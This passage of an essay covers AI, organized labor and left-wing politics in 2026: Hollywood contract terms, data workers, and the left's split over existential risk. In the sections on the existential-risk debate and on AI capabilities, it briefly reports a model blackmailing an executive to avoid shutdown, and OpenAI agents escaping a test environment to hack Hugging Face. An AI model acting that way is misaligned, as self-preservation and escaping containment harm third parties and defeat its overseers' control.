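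The actors gained more. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists changes that answer several of the questions members had asked in 2023:

- Replicas built from existing material now have a minimum price, the daily rate for an actor, and can earn residuals.
- For films and shows that start shooting from July 2027, a producer needs consent to use a replica to dub an actor into another language.
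- Producers must restrict access to replicas and protect them from copying. The 2023 contract had no rules on storage.
- Producers can't use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused to do the work. Under the 2023 terms, a producer who had obtained consent before a strike could go on using the replica within the limits of that consent.

Of these, the strike rule matters most to the labor position, because a strike puts little pressure on an employer that can carry on with copies of the strikers.

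Synthetic performers were the hardest subject. By then Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", had been widely publicized. People in Hollywood expected the union to ask for a "Tilly Tax", under which a producer who used a synthetic would pay into a fund what a human actor would have earned, and so save nothing on wages. According to studio sources quoted in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios refused to consider it because they saw synthetics as still hypothetical.

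Instead, producers agreed not to put a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. It must add more value than either a real actor in person or a digital replica of one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that this rules out most excuses. If a producer says a scene is too dangerous for an actor, the union can ask why the producer can't use a replica and pay the actor it is based on. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the wages the producer saved.

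According to TheWrap, however, the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland said that a company's uncertainty about how an arbitrator would rule "is itself a deterrent". That may be true while synthetics are new, but the first few rulings, which could favor either side, will remove the uncertainty.

The actors got much the same right as the writers to notice and discussion about AI training. It applies when a studio is paid to license performances to an unaffiliated company for a commercial AI system that the public can use. A studio that trains a private system on its own library doesn't have to give notice under this clause. SAG-AFTRA had already won more from advertisers, in 2025 contracts for commercials that prohibit training generative AI on members' performances without consent.

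The actors approved the 2026 deal with 91.42% in favor, but only 19.25% of eligible members voted, according to Media City Groove. That means about 18% of eligible members voted yes. The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three, which some members thought was too long when AI was changing so quickly.

### Data workers

Many of the workers AI depends on have much less power than a Hollywood actor. They label the examples that AI systems learn from and remove violent or abusive material. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label text for OpenAI. Some of the text described murder and the sexual abuse of children in detail. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. It had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover its other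 costs.

Some of these workers have since organized. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on material for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT met in Nairobi and voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Unions from several countries started a global alliance of content moderators there in April 2025. Its demands included living wages and mental health care.

But outsourcing makes it hard for workers to know whom to bargain with. The technology company sets the budget and the pace, while the contractor signs the employment contract. If the contractor's workers become expensive or troublesome, the technology company can take the work elsewhere. Moderators who lost their jobs when Sama stopped moderating Facebook sued Meta and the contractors in Kenya. Meta argued that the Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but in September 2024 an appeals court ruled that the case could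 go ahead. In the United States, WIRED reported in September 2025 that more than 200 contract workers who improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions.

### What bargaining cannot reach

A union contract binds only the employers that sign it. AI companies that copy scripts from the internet have no agreement with the writers' guild, so the guild has had to fight them by other means. In December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of the major studios, urging them to act against AI companies that were using writers' work. In October 2026 it joined briefs supporting The New York Times in its copyright case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

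American labor law also requires employers to bargain over some subjects, mainly wages, hours and working conditions, but lets them decline to discuss others. Actors can bargain over a studio's use of their faces, but they can't make OpenAI negotiate over how powerful its next model should be. A union worried about that has to turn to politics.

Strikes work because the employer needs the strikers. If AI became able to do most of a union's work well, the studios could wait out a strike and lose little. The labor position therefore depends more on AI's abilities than it first appears, since unions can ignore whether machines will surpass people only while employers still need people. This gives unions a reason to win enforceable rules early, as the actors did on replicas, but a contract expires after a few years, and the union then has to bargain again with whatever power it has left.

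Most American workers can't use this remedy, since only about one in ten belongs to a union, and the share is lower in private companies. Unions also bargain for people who already have jobs. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer people, without laying anyone off, the people who miss out, such as new graduates, have no employer to strike against and no contract to enforce. Staffing minimums like the writers' can help them, because they require a studio to fill a certain number of jobs, but few workers outside Hollywood's writers' rooms have similar protection against AI.

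## The left's dispute over existential risk, and whether AI follows party lines

Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known socialist in American politics, made two different cases against AI in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that on 16 April he stood with union leaders and attacked "AI oligarchs" who, he said, want to replace human workers. About two weeks later he hosted a panel on human extinction. Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher who attended and admired the first event, called his remarks at the second "nonsense".

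### Sanders's panel and the ban bill

The panelists were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. Sanders told them the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". He wanted a pause on AI development and an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons. He said he had heard no serious discussion in the Senate of the threat.

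Krueger explained how people might lose control. He was worried about agents, systems that can pursue a task for a long time without human oversight. He said AI companies were already using AI to write most of their code and were trying to automate their research too. He thought they might reach superintelligence in about five years, and he would be surprised if it took 20. People would then, he said, lose their relevance, later their power, and finally the resources they need to live. He compared this to how humans wipe out other species by destroying their habitats for human projects. Zeng disagreed, and hoped that people could teach a superintelligence compassion for weaker species.

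In early September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules, and would direct the government to seek treaties with other countries (Phillips, 2026, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*). Sanders and Casar introduced the bill later that month, and it has not become law.

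Some union leaders have also taken up the warning. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

### Phillips's wolf

On 17 September, Leigh Phillips published an article in Jacobin, the American socialist magazine, arguing with other socialists. The British author Richard Seymour had just called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game, and the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson had asked how AI could kill everyone on earth.

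Phillips grants them that Silicon Valley oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and that earlier predictions of doom, from overpopulation to the Y2K computer bug, came to nothing. But in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, Phillips argues, the wolf is real, and people fail to respond when it comes because of the earlier false alarms. Those who suspect criti-hype therefore still need to look at the evidence.

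His evidence is mostly about who is worried. He cites people and institutions that have no AI to sell: independent academics, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of risks to banks, and the British government's AI Security Institute. He also cites Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a good answer to Seymour, since a publicity campaign doesn't explain why a central banker would join in or why an employee would quit. It doesn't answer Robinson, because sincere people can be wrong. Krueger's account of people slowly losing power and resources is at least an attempt at the mechanism Robinson asked for, and it doesn't depend on someone building a robot in a secret laboratory.

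Phillips also notes that someone can find extinction implausible and still think advanced AI is far more dangerous than the skeptics admit. Jacobin described the practical task as a "pincer movement" of labor power and state regulation. It also warned against treating whistleblowers as tech bros or the workers who build data centers as class traitors.

Garrison Lovely had made a similar plea in an earlier Jacobin cover story. In *my cover story in jacobin on ai capitalism and the x risk*, he recalled that friends on the left had told him capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, but this did not reassure him.

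### The reply from Bender, Hanna and Maréchal

The fullest criticism of Sanders from the left comes from Bender and Hanna (2026) in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a podcast episode recorded on 4 May with Maréchal as their guest. They played clips from the panel and stopped to object, often with jokes, but made several distinct arguments.

One disagreement is about the word "species". Sanders asked what it would mean if human beings "no longer were the smartest species on the planet", and Krueger spoke of "summoning an alien species". Bender objected that Sanders was treating superintelligence as if it already existed and then setting the human species against it. Hanna added that intelligence is hard to quantify and that superior intelligence doesn't by itself lead to domination. Tegmark had pointed out that humans are the ones outside the cages at a zoo, but Hanna thought this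 showed only that humans like to put animals in cages.

The objection works against the species metaphor. A species evolves and reproduces, and no company owns it, whereas a company designs and sells an AI system and can withdraw it. Calling the system a species leaves out the company. But the danger doesn't depend on the metaphor. Bender remarked that viruses and bacteria can also kill us, which helps Krueger's argument because it means that something can be deadly without being a mind or a rival species.

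Maréchal mainly complained that such talk hides the people responsible for the machines, as Gebru and her co-authors had argued in 2023. By contrast, everyone who discusses nuclear weapons understands that humans decide how to use them. The complaint is unfair to Sanders, whose account of AI as a runaway train includes the very rich people building it. It is fairer to Krueger, who according to Hanna said too little about the officials and managers who choose to connect AI to critical systems.

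Bender also doubted that an AI treaty could work like the nuclear treaties, in which governments made promises about their own actions, because it would have to cover private companies. Existing treaties already cover companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires each member state to ban its citizens and companies from making chemical weapons.

Maréchal suspected that Sanders had mistaken effective altruists for allies because they are at odds with the tech billionaires around Trump. Effective altruists are also putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Maréchal saw the urgent problem as the tech industry's influence over the US government and the resulting damage to democracy and human rights.

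### Does alarm about extinction crowd out present harms?

Hanna said that policymaking on existential risk was "taking all the other oxygen out of the room". This repeats the distraction argument, which contains separate claims about what worries the public and what legislators do.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, and then rated their concern about different risks. The catastrophe headlines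 made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, participants worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This counts strongly against the claim about the public. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. They did not measure laws, research funding or months of news coverage. Senators' working time is also more limited than survey respondents' capacity for worry.

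Hanna's example of the second claim is SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. She said it had foreclosed policy on discrimination, labor protections and transparency about training data. A bill against discrimination by automated decision systems did fail in the same session, though business lobbying may explain its failure just as well. But California also passed a law that year requiring developers to publish information about their training data, and another protecting performers from contracts that give away their digital replicas.

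Bender's own example from Washington is weaker. As proof that Congress was already listening, she recalled that Senator Chuck Schumer had devoted one of his nine AI forums entirely to existential risk, but the other eight were for other subjects.

Some organizations work on both kinds of harm. In spring 2026 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and its allies sent Congress a letter about employers' use of AI, discrimination and workers' rights. The Future of Life Institute signed it in May, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), though signing a letter takes little effort.

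Maréchal has heard progressives in Washington say that the same policies would address both sets of problems, and thinks this is impossible because the risk of extinction is made up. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a law making developers liable for the harm their systems cause would help someone injured by a chatbot whether or not AI could ever kill everyone. The overlap has limits, since a ban on superintelligence would not help a man police arrested after a false face-recognition match.

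### How much the systems can do

Bender thinks artificial superintelligence is "never gonna happen". Much of the podcast episode depends on this belief, and especially on two objections to the evidence that AI is improving. Hanna discussed SWE-bench, a set of programming problems on which the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. She objected that such tests show little about real work, and Bender objected that the solutions may have been in the training data. When Tegmark described an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down, Bender said that Anthropic had just been writing interactive fiction with a chatbot.

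These doubts about a benchmark were reasonable, but they don't apply to the mathematics of late 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October with a computer-checked proof. The hypothesis was a widely used assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. In December an internal model at Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The answers couldn't have been in the training data, because nobody had them. And solving an open problem is mathematical research, whereas a benchmark only stands in for a programmer's job.

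Calling a language model a program that predicts words reveals very little about what it can achieve, though the description may still be accurate.

Two months after the podcast, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. The fiction explanation doesn't cover this incident either. The hack is evidence that developers can lose control of their systems for a time, but not that such a loss would end in extinction.

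So the critics' claim that AI is feeble has lost most of its support, and so has the argument that extinction is impossible because the systems are only elaborate autocomplete. Maréchal's point about work has lost less support, because Maréchal mentors people, negotiates and wins their trust, and a computer can't check any of that the way it checks a proof. Other parts of the critics' case don't depend on AI being weak. People at OpenAI decided how to run the test from which the agents escaped, and a more capable AI gives its owners more power over their employees.

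### Is the left ignoring AI?

The belief that AI is autocomplete had already caused a quarrel in February 2026. In the Transformer newsletter article *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argued that the left had decided to hate and mock AI, and so to ignore it, and was leaving the debate to the right. He showed that The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 had all described chatbots as machines that rearrange or predict text without understanding it. He traced the idea to Bender and thought it might have been defensible in 2023. He acknowledged that Sanders was an exception.

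Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labor, replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. In *The Critics are Right*, Catherine Bracy said that rebuttals like his made a strong case that the left "owns this space right now". But she mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, arguing that a public that sees AI as revolutionary won't listen to people who call it fancy autocomplete. A writer at the gaming site Aftermath was much ruder, complaining that Kagan-Kans wrote as if generative AI were the only technology that matters, and pointing out that leftists love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines.

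The two sides were partly talking about different things. Kagan-Kans meant the left's magazines and intellectuals, and he was largely right about their view of what AI can do. But "ignore" is the wrong word for a movement whose unions had shut down Hollywood partly over AI three years earlier. The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics* made the more precise complaint that socialist and humanist alternatives existed mostly as signals "without much of an agenda behind them", although the ban bill is at least an agenda, whatever its merits.

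### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought several hundred people to a Washington hotel for the Pro-Human Assembly. Sanders spoke, followed directly by Steve Bannon, Trump's former White House strategist. Tegmark had been hoping for such a pairing since the spring, when he told Sanders's panel about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition".

The other speakers were just as mixed. World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) listed Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who negotiated the Hollywood actors' contracts for SAG-AFTRA, and Weingarten. Speakers from the Republican right included Senator Marsha Blackburn, Representative Chip Roy and Amy Kremer, whose earlier group organized the Trump rally of 6 January 2021. Curi's *Scoop* (2026), an Axios preview of the event, also named an archbishop, an evangelical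 leader, two film actors and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot.

*AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders called regulating AI neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". This sounds like the species-level framing, but Sanders and Bannon both spent much of their time attacking the rich. Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding political groups that campaign against candidates who want AI regulated, and Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". Sanders also warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*).

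The institute's own program also mixes the two. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which it issued in March, demands that humanity keep control over its future and opposes AI monopolies and government bailouts for AI companies.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology before anything else, and preferred an executive order to a law because Congress would take too long. These plans are hard to combine because the United States would be asking China to cooperate while cutting it off from American technology.

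The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, saw the event as a betrayal and accused Sanders and the unions of making the far right respectable and diverting popular anger at Trump. It also noted that billionaires had funded the institute whose speakers denounced oligarchs. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it about $665 million in 2021. This funding doesn't make the warnings false, but it is relevant to the class argument because a movement against oligarchs that depends on a few very large donors could lose its income if it threatened them.

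AI also divides people who are usually allies. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez support a moratorium on new data centers, but Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported that leaders at the AFL-CIO's convention in June did not. The building trades have construction jobs at stake.

### Voters and Congress

American voters are much less divided over AI than over most political questions. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reported a February 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters by the Future of Life Institute, in which more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI and wanted companies held accountable for harm. That poll deserves some caution because an advocacy group wrote it and respondents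 chose between opposing statements, so they could favor human control without giving anything up for it. Neither result shows that voters would choose a candidate because of AI.

The parties' leaders are further apart. In the days before the assembly, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Trump answered that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies, not Congress, should police safety. The bill he was about to bring to a vote dealt with data centers' effect on electricity prices. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly.

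The bills follow the same pattern. Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wrote the ban on superintelligence with Casar. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three other major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Two come from Democrats, Representative Lori Trahan and Senator Adam Schiff. The third, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer.
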